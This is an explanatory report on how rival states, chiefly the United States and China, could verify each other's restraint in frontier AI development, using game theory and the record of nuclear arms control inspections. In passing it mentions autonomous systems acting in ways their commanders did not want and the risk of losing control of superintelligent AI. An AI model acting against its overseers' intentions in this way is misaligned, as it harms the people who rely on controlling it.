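# Verification and transparency of AI development as a basis for trust between rival states

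## What must a state know about a rival before it will hold back?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another state is keeping a commitment. Arms controllers developed it largely for nuclear weapons, where much of the evidence was large objects that satellites could photograph or inspectors could count. Researchers and officials now ask whether it could also support agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of those models, and both governments treat them as a source of economic and military strength.

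A recurring objection to proposals to slow AI development is that a government that restrains its own companies may lose the lead to a rival that does not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines Plan A, an attempt by the forecasting group AI Futures Project to answer this objection. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In the meantime, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Whether either government could accept this plan depends on what it could find out about the other, and how soon.

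### The security dilemma

The difficulty is much older than AI. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic account, argues that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Because no world government exists to enforce promises, each state arms to protect itself, and its neighbours have to take those arms into account whatever their purpose. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring British troops nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet threatened Britain,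 but noted that the British fleet already put German trade and colonies at risk.

Officials can overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain gained an advantage. If both built, Britain wasted money but was otherwise no worse off. If only Russia built, Britain was much worse off. The memorandum's reasoning favored building, but it omitted the possibility that neither side would build.

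### Trust and assurance

A government that would like to stop building can look for trust, which is a belief about the rival's intentions, or assurance, which is evidence that it would see the rival cheating in time to respond.

Wheeler (2008) reports the political scientist Andrew Kydd's 2005 definition of trust as the belief that the other side "prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation". Wheeler considers such calculated trust inadequate. Following the philosopher Martin Hollis, he holds that real trust requires a willingness to pass up a gain, which a purely self-interested actor can never show. Under either definition, trust concerns what the rival wants, which can change. Jervis pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves.

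Jervis wrote that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that the other side would never turn aggressive. It could give warning, though, which is valuable to a state with what he called a "margin of time and error". Such a state can survive being cheated for a while, so it need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

Three terms describe ways of getting such warning. Transparency means making information about one's own programmes available to others, whether or not they can check it. A government that publishes the location and size of its largest data centres is practising transparency, even if the figures later turn out to be wrong. Verification means testing such claims, for instance by having foreign inspectors count the chips in one of those data centres. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception equipment, which it uses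 to monitor another state without that state's help, for instance by photographing a data centre under construction.

A confidence-building measure is a step such as notification, data exchange or a hotline that lowers the risk of misjudgement without limiting weapons. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as an example. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near one another, without either having to give up any ships.

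CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) argues that verification depends on whether the parties have sufficient transparency, which a state's own intelligence collection sometimes provides. A treaty with inspectors is therefore not always necessary. But information that reassures a rival may also reveal where a state's forces are weak.

### How a frontier model is made

Monitoring AI development means monitoring a production process with several stages. A developer first buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips and houses them in data centres with a large supply of electricity and cooling. The chips then carry out a training run, the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. During the run, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, billions of them or more, until the model predicts text and other data well. Specialists call this processing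 work compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

After initial training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, human judgements, and tasks such as programming where a computer can score the result. This teaches the model to follow instructions and work through long problems, and can make it considerably more capable.

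The developer may then use the model internally before anyone outside has access, for example to write code or run experiments for the next model. This stage is called internal deployment. The developer may later release the model, either by giving customers access or by publishing its weights, the numbers learned in training, for others to run.

According to Gan, a laboratory divides the same chips among serving customers, research to make models stronger and research to make them safer. If a developer promises to stop only the research that makes models stronger, its chips will keep running, so the promise is about what it uses them for.

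### A worked example

Suppose two states must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below show what each outcome is worth to a state.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | −4 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, so a state that was certain its rival would hold back would do the same, and get 3 rather than 2. But no state can be certain. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*). With these payoffs, restraint is better only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%, so even a government that thinks its rival is 80% likely to comply should race.

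The main obstacle to restraint is the −4 payoff for holding back while the rival races. Jervis held that fear of exploitation is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. If the state could detect a racing rival early enough to restart its own programme, and this raised the payoff from −4 to 0, restraint would be worthwhile once *p*, the probability that the rival also holds back, reached 50%. The threshold falls, even if the state trusts its rival no more than before, because the state has less to lose by being wrong.

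Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The first name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if everyone stays at his post to trap a stag. Each may chase a rabbit instead, for fear that another hunter will do so first.

If a secret lead would bring lasting power, racing against a restrained rival might be worth 4 instead of 2. With that one change to the original table, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better than restraint whether the rival restrains (4 against 3) or races (1 against −4), so a state will race even if it is certain that its rival will comply. In Kydd's terms, a state with these preferences is itself untrustworthy, and its rival has good reason not to trust it.

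Early detection can remove the incentive to cheat, even when rival states don't trust each other. Suppose that when a state catches a cheat early, it resumes its own programme and both sides end up with a payoff of 1. If the chance of early detection is *d*, cheating on a restrained rival is worth 4(1 − *d*) + 1*d*, or 4 − 3*d*. At *d* = 1/3, this equals 3, the same as the payoff from complying, so the state gains nothing by cheating.

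A one-in-three chance of detection is the bare minimum, because at that level cheating is no better than mutual restraint, but a state that restrains still risks a payoff of −4 whenever it fails to detect cheating. If the chance rises to two in three, the payoff for racing against a restrained rival drops to 2 and the payoff for restraint against a racing rival rises to about −0.7. The game then becomes a stag hunt again, in which restraint is the better choice once a state is more than 62.5% confident that its rival will also restrain. Jervis noted that states can also reduce the stakes by breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones, though this too works only if each side can see whether the other has kept its word before the next step.

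Gan reaches a similar figure with a fuller model, which assumes payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that nobody answers and 1.0 for an open race. With these payoffs, a detection chance of about 32% removes the gain from cheating. That chance may deter a government that weighs the risks and gains, but it gives little protection against one that does not, because cheating would still succeed about 68% of the time.

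Gan also shows that the time available to detect cheating shrinks as a pause goes on. In the example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance that begins after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years needs 5.7. Detection that takes ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. The exact figures depend on the scenario, but the time available should shrink in any pause during which states keep accumulating chips.

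### Which game is it?

Researchers disagree about which of the two games AI competition resembles. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report by the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, even where both would gain by slowing down together. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks exceed that advantage.

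*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure immediately, while the danger from AI that departs from its makers' intentions lies in the future. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. It finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would yield the most growth.

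By contrast, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, then a race towards it invites attack by a frightened rival, raises the risk of losing control of the system, and concentrates dangerous power at home. A rational government would therefore prefer to abstain if its rival did too, which makes the race a trust dilemma. Checks on compliance need not be perfect, because the trust required falls as mutual racing gets worse. In the first table, lowering the value of mutual racing from 1 to −2 reduces the threshold from 83% to 67%.

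In their own illustration, a government could accept all this and still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds. Evidence that lowered its estimate for China from 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

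*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, gives the point at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough, however bad it would be to lose the race. Similarly, in the worked example, the −4 affects how much trust a state needs, but whether trust can help at all depends on the choice between 2 and 4.

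The two states need not be in the same position, either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), finds four possible "worlds". In one, each state pauses whatever the other does. In another, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. The third is the trust dilemma. In the fourth, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, and the laggard takes the opportunity to race on. Which world the states are in depends heavily on how harmful each government believes a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning.

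Nobody has measured those beliefs in Washington or Beijing, so the models rest on assumptions about them. The dispute is therefore more about what leaders fear and what they think a lead would bring than about game theory. A new government or a bad accident could change those fears or expectations. Evidence about the rival's conduct is useful in both the stag hunt, where it reduces the trust a state needs, and the prisoner's dilemma, where trust is no use without it.

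Three problems make that evidence hard to get for AI. A state or company may not disclose a programme, so inspectors have nothing to visit. Known programmes are also hard to follow because the work happens inside companies and data centres and can change within months. CNAS warned that as military capability moves into software, governments may find it harder to judge one another's strength. Finally, other states may first see a new capability in an operation whose meaning is unclear, such as a network intrusion or an encounter with an autonomous vessel. CNAS noted that autonomous systems may act in ways their commanders would not have wanted. A government could therefore know whose machine it was and still misread the rival's intent.

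## How did nuclear rivals check each other, and what did the checking achieve?

For four decades after 1945, the Soviet Union rejected nearly every proposal to allow foreign inspectors on its soil. The United States instead learned to count Soviet weapons from outside the country, and the first treaties limited only what both sides could count that way. Inspectors of nuclear forces first arrived in 1988, when relations between the two governments were already changing.

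### Proposals that failed

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect for violations, but the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were operating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and they explain the plan's failure in different ways. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic manoeuvring and worries about sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The sequence alone would have been hard to accept,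 since it exposed the Soviet Union to inspection while the United States still had a monopoly.

At the 1955 Geneva summit, President Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev dismissed this "Open Skies" proposal as espionage. From 1956, American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet territory without permission, until Soviet air defences shot one down in May 1960. A few months later, a Corona satellite returned film from orbit for the first time.

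Secrecy had meanwhile hidden Soviet weakness, and American fears went far beyond the evidence. In August 1958 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) about a year after fielding its first, and 500 within two or three years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the resulting "missile gap". In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. That September, with much better satellite coverage, they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

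Early in 1963 the American and Soviet governments came close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, according to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than calculated figures. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. American opponents of a ban argued that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how easily a state could dig such a cavity and contain the explosion, and each camp chose the assumptions that suited it. The treaty agreed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer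 space and in the sea, but still allowed them underground.

The comprehensive nuclear test ban opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force, despite better instruments for detecting tests. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the treaty's network of about 300 sensor stations has detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

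### Counting launchers from above

SALT I, the pair of agreements the two countries reached in 1972, contained no inspections. Baker notes that the Soviets had rejected them for fear of espionage. Instead, the agreements protected national technical means, the satellites and sensors each side used to monitor the other, from interference such as jamming. Both sides also promised not to impede this monitoring through deliberate concealment, a rule that would forbid, for example, stretching nets over mobile missiles. Ordinary building practices could continue, so a shipyard could go on assembling submarines under a roof. A joint commission took up complaints in private.

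The SALT I negotiators chose to limit missile launchers because satellites could photograph them. Silos take months to dig, and a finished submarine has to leave its construction hall with its launch tubes on board. The agreement froze the number of launchers, which left the United States with 1,054 for ICBMs and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. But a photograph of a closed silo could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both sides kept fitting missiles with several warheads, each able to strike a different target, so their arsenals grew despite the freeze on launchers.

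Flight tests supplied some of the missing information. A missile under test radios measurements, known as telemetry, to its engineers, and foreign listening posts can pick up the same signals. Analysts can use them to work out how heavy a load the missile carries and how many warheads it releases. This mattered a good deal under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, because it assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. START I therefore obliged both sides to share their flight-test data and banned the obvious ways of hiding it: encrypting it, jamming foreign receivers, broadcasting in a narrow beam, or storing the measurements in a capsule that falls to the ground. Baker counts 11 permitted exceptions a year.

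### Letting inspectors in

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles, with their dimensions and locations. Inspectors compared the list with what they found on the bases, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, then 10, until inspections ended in 2001.

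At a few missile assembly plants, about 30 foreign monitors lived outside the fence and never went inside. They watched the perimeter and used tape measures, scales and, if necessary, an X-ray scanner to check anything leaving by the gates that was big enough to hold a banned missile.

A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation. Inspectors still had to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this problem with the Soviet SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked alike from outside but carried different sets of warheads. Specialists built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons the warheads gave off, without opening the missile.

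New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, meaning warheads ready for launch, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800. Twice a year, each side gave the other a database of these items with their locations and serial numbers. Between exchanges, each side notified the other whenever an item moved, changed status or left service. The two governments had sent more than 25,000 of these notifications by early 2023.

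Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads sat on each missile. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads, which had covers to hide their design.

Even a few such visits can expose widespread cheating. Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten. Checking one missile at random has a 10% chance of finding a false entry, while ten checks over a year have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That is close to the two-in-three chance of detection that turned the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier worked example back into a stag hunt. A state that cheats on only one missile will probably escape detection, but it gains very little. Baker adds that declarations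 are easier to disprove when they list each base separately. An inspector can disprove such a report at the first base visited, but would have had to find most of Russia's force to disprove a national total.

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side checked | What stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles; missile defences | Satellites and other national technical means | Warheads, bombers, stored missiles |
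| INF (1987) | Total ban on ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Satellites, declarations, inspections, monitors at factory gates | Warheads removed from the missiles; missiles on ships and aircraft |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads assigned to them | As for INF, plus flight-test data | Stored warheads |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | Satellites, data exchanges, notifications, 18 inspections a year | Stored warheads, shorter-range weapons |

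No treaty ever counted the whole stock of warheads. The United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, some of them retired, so New START's limit of 1,550 covered less than a third. A warhead is small and easy to move or store indoors, and inspecting one closely may reveal its design. Inspectors also did not visit the plants that made warheads or the laboratories that designed them. Both countries could develop new weapons as long as the finished launchers stayed within the limits. New START dropped the permanent monitors at missile plants because negotiators had found them expensive and not very useful.

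### Did the counting keep the competition stable?

Verification is meant to stop governments from arming against imaginary forces by showing them the real ones. The end of the missile gap is good evidence that photographs can correct a wild estimate, but weaker evidence that they produce restraint. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though it knew it was ahead. Washington announced in October 1961 that the Soviet Union was behind. A year later the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, and many historians count its exposed inferiority among Khrushchev's motives. After SALT I, the two sides could count each other's launchers reliably, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986.

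Another explanation credits secure retaliatory forces. By the late 1960s each country could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so miscounting the other side's missiles by fifty no longer endangered either country's survival. Jervis thought this "margin of time and error" made imperfect warning useful. Much of the margin depended on weapons that the rival could not find. The treaties counted submarines' launch tubes but left the submarines free to hide at sea. START I let a party suspend almost all verification in a crisis and disperse its forces, because neither government would accept a rule that might make its weapons easier to destroy.

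Rough nuclear parity helps explain when the superpowers reached agreements. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and SALT I came once the Soviet Union had caught up. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, similarly argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons, became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb.

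Political change probably explains why Soviet leaders accepted inspections in 1987. The methods were mostly counting and measuring, which were already possible in 1955, but the leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev placed less value on secrecy. Deep reductions could also go ahead with little verification of their own. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions, although START I, which did, was in force for most of the treaty's life. American intelligence agencies told their government that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance without START I, but that Russia would probably comply because a larger arsenal cost too much to maintain.

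These influences all operated at once from about 1970, so nobody can isolate the effect of verification. The most plausible reading is that secure forces and parity gave both governments a reason to accept limits, and verification let them write limits precise enough to sign and defend at home. Better monitoring did not create a reason where there was none. Daley likewise argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint on AI.

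### How much cheating got through?

In a study written at Stanford University, Baker examined how often nuclear verification missed a serious violation. He used a textbook, the treaty texts, negotiators' accounts, and reports from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. He divided the agreements into American–Soviet arms limits, test bans, and treaties to stop other states from acquiring the bomb. In each category, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure.

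That result is weaker than it sounds, because few states are known to have tried to cheat. Baker finds one allegation of serious secret cheating under the best-inspected American–Russian treaties. In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. American officials later traced its development to the mid-2000s, when inspections had ended and monitoring relied on satellites and other intelligence. Baker tentatively judges the monitoring adequate. Slow detection is tolerable for missiles because a country needs years to build enough of them to matter. In Gan's scenario for an AI pause, however, a secret advance could succeed within six to nine months.

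A short run of successes also leaves much uncertainty. If a system caught only half of all cheats, it would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three in a row. Baker acknowledges that cheating that stayed secret would not appear in his data, though he doubts there are many such cases. States that build a bomb usually want others to know, and new governments tend to reveal what their predecessors hid.

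The weaker systems did fail. Under the original safeguards of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the accounts. The agency aims for a 90–95% chance of noticing the loss of the most sensitive material, and it inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. No state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under these checks, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret sites while their declared sites were under inspection. The outside world learned how far Iraq had got only after its defeat in 1991. From the late 1990s, many states accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places. Long delays remain, and for 2021 the IAEA had not finished judging whether undeclared activity existed in 60 of the 132 states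 with such protocols. It relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious places.

*Trust but Quantify*, a 2026 study by Wan, Miars and colleagues from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. It assessed six features: the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, inspectors' independence from the parties, whether inspections happen automatically, provision for national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. The team chose the weights, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and depth of access. START I scored highest (58.69), followed by New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.82.

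Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the American–Soviet treaties to political symmetry, since each side had the same reasons and the same ability to demand access. This explanation fits the history, but the index is rough. It grew out of a two-day research event. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers go anywhere on the continent at any time, but it scores 17.35, below the Biological Weapons Convention. The index also grades what a treaty permits on paper, so New START would have kept its score of 56.84 after its inspections stopped.

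### The end of New START

On-site inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty while promising to respect its limits, and the exchange of data ended. Each country could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but could no longer inspect a missile to count its warheads. The State Department told Congress in early 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times during the previous year.

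The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without an agreed cap for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two countries negotiated a successor. Donald Trump declined, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such treaties.

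In May Trump raised the idea of a three-way cap on warheads with Xi Jinping in Beijing and told reporters that the response was very positive, according to Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). The United States had also sent Russia and China detailed proposals for possible first steps, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Later that month Xi and Putin jointly declared that the United States had been irresponsible not to work on a replacement treaty, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

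The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of its kind. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their declaration, which has two sentences on nuclear weapons. One repeats the formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The other promises three-way talks on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The leaders set no limits or timetable.

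China's position is unclear. It has more than 600 warheads and has long insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it accepts limits. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that it still does. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement for the summit left out the demand. American and Chinese officials last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023.

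Russian officials soon lowered expectations. The day after the summit, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds to say that a formal dialogue would begin, either with Washington alone or among all three countries, the newspaper Kommersant reported in *Ryabkov* (2026). A week later, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risk were scheduled, the news agency Bashinform reported in *Ushakov* (2026).

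The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a modest step: an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to notify each other of missile launches, building on the agreements Russia already has with each of the other two. A more ambitious idea is for all three to promise voluntarily to stay under New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would be unlikely to reach even if it loaded every launcher it has. Satellites could check much of that promise, but they could not check warheads, for which New START's inspectors had been most useful.

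### Nuclear arms control as a model for AI

Counting worked because of the weapons' physical properties. Silos, submarines and bombers are large, take years to build, number in the hundreds or low thousands, and have almost no civilian use. A new missile must be flight-tested before anyone can rely on it, and radar can track the test. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation. Where these properties were not enough, negotiators wrote rules to make the weapons easier to check. START I required different types of missile to have visibly different features, and some treaties required the owner to open a roof so that a satellite could see the weapons. Other technologies are much harder to inspect. Daley borrows the example of a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

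Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, defend the nuclear model by arguing that the stakes are comparable and that no other field has as long a record of hostile superpowers building checks both could accept. They also list the differences: companies rather than governments lead AI development, the product is digital, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Missile inspectors could rely on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat, but no equivalent test yet shows in advance what harm an AI model could do.

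Baker is optimistic, and he avoids that last problem by considering only rules on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. He asks whether checking those chips would be harder than the checks nuclear states have accepted. Governments have disclosed the sites of their reactors and even of their missile bases, so they could conceivably disclose their data centres too. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. His optimism depends on two conditions. Engineers must first develop ways to check how a chip is used without exposing its owner's secrets, and governments must set up a limited system early so that they can strengthen it later. The nuclear record supports the second condition, since every strong system grew from a weaker one, but it cannot show that engineers can meet the first.

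Critics cited in Hatz's review point to weaknesses in the comparison between AI and nuclear material. Chips emit no radiation, and a trained model's weights can be copied, unlike a bomb. Many critics reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" because software is diffuse, the IAEA itself has struggled to enforce its rules, and governments don't share a view of AI's danger as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it gives analysts a vocabulary and shows what to avoid. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does little to show that an AI treaty could be verified.

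Daley accepts arms control's methods as a guide for AI but doubts that rivals would have the same strategic reasons to accept limits. Some nuclear treaties rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, but a government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has no comparable reason to stop. On this view, the nuclear record is most relevant where neither side expects to stay ahead for good.

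Safeguards on uranium are a closer precedent for AI than the weapons treaties that people who use the nuclear analogy tend to cite. Those treaties have the best record, but they limited weapons that had no other purpose. AI chips are more like uranium, which most countries use peacefully and a few have tried to turn into bombs. Safeguards worked well for monitoring declared sites but poorly for finding undeclared ones. Limits on AI chips would face a further problem. Uranium stays equally dangerous from year to year, but as training methods improve, developers can get stronger models from the same chips. A limit on computing that was safe when diplomats signed it may therefore come to permit what they meant to prevent.

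## What can outsiders see of AI development?

A foreign government can learn a good deal about what goes into a frontier model, because the chips are bought in a traded market and the data centres that hold them are large. It can also test the finished model if the developer releases it. Between those two stages, the developer works on the model internally for months, and outsiders mostly know only what it chooses to tell them.

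### From chips to release

| Stage | What a foreign government can observe | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Manufacturers' sales, trade records, export licences | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Buildings and power | Construction, cooling plant, substations | Which chips are inside and what they are running |
| Staff | Job advertisements, research papers, moves between companies | What people are working on now |
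| Training run | Company announcements, perhaps a change in power use | When a run started, how large it is, what it is for |
| Algorithmic improvements | Published methods, clues from released models | Methods that the company keeps to itself |
| Later training | Differences between released versions | How much further training took place, and on what tasks |
| Internal deployment | Company statements, leaks | Which models exist, what they can do, how staff use them |
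| Release | The model's behaviour, and its weights if published | Stronger versions held back, abilities that testers miss |

Chips are the easiest input to count for a whole country. Only a few companies design the most powerful ones, and most are made in Taiwan, so analysts can estimate supply from sales figures and trade records. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American developer OpenAI, roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million AI chips. Even if that total were accurate to within 2%, it could be off by 100,000 chips, enough for a very large training run. A national total also doesn't show who is renting the chips.

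Satellites can photograph a large data centre during construction, and the size of its electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, needs 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 chips. This estimate depends heavily on the power needed per chip, which differs between chip generations.

Staff can reveal a secret programme, sometimes by ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A halt in publication is weaker evidence in AI, because companies also keep their methods secret from commercial competitors.

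A training run is much harder to observe than a missile's flight test, which radar can track. Training happens indoors, on chips that may have been running a model for customers the day before, and a satellite photograph of the building would look much the same on both days. A better training method is even harder to observe, since it may be only an idea and some code. Anyone can compare two released versions of a model and find that the newer one is better at programming, but they cannot tell from this whether the developer spent a week or three months on the improvement.

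Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that internal deployment is hard to follow because it produces none of the evidence that emerges once a company sells a model, when customers complain about it, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors look for its weaknesses. Even the company's own government cannot reliably find out which internal models exist or what they can do, and a foreign government has less access.

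The internal version may also differ from the one that customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper note that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training runs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company can permanently keep a model for its own use.

### Distinguishability and integration

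States can sometimes reach an agreement on a technology that is hard to observe. Inspectors can make up for what satellites miss, if the inspected state can accept the risks of letting them in. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties of a technology to explain when an agreement is likely.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian form. It is high when the two differ in appearance, development and deployment, and when converting one into the other takes a long time. When it is low, a state needs more information to be sure its rival is complying.

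Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in other military work. It determines how much an inspector will learn about matters outside the agreement. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft, but one at a drone factory may learn how the host would supply its army in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the two properties to 24 weapons technologies. They split some technologies into separate cases because these had changed so much over time, which made 29 cases in all. The table shows where they placed some of them.

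| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range rockets after 1970 | Detection is the main problem: nuclear technology, biology before 1953 |
| **Many uses** | Disclosure is the main problem: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, space technology after 1970, biology after 1953 |

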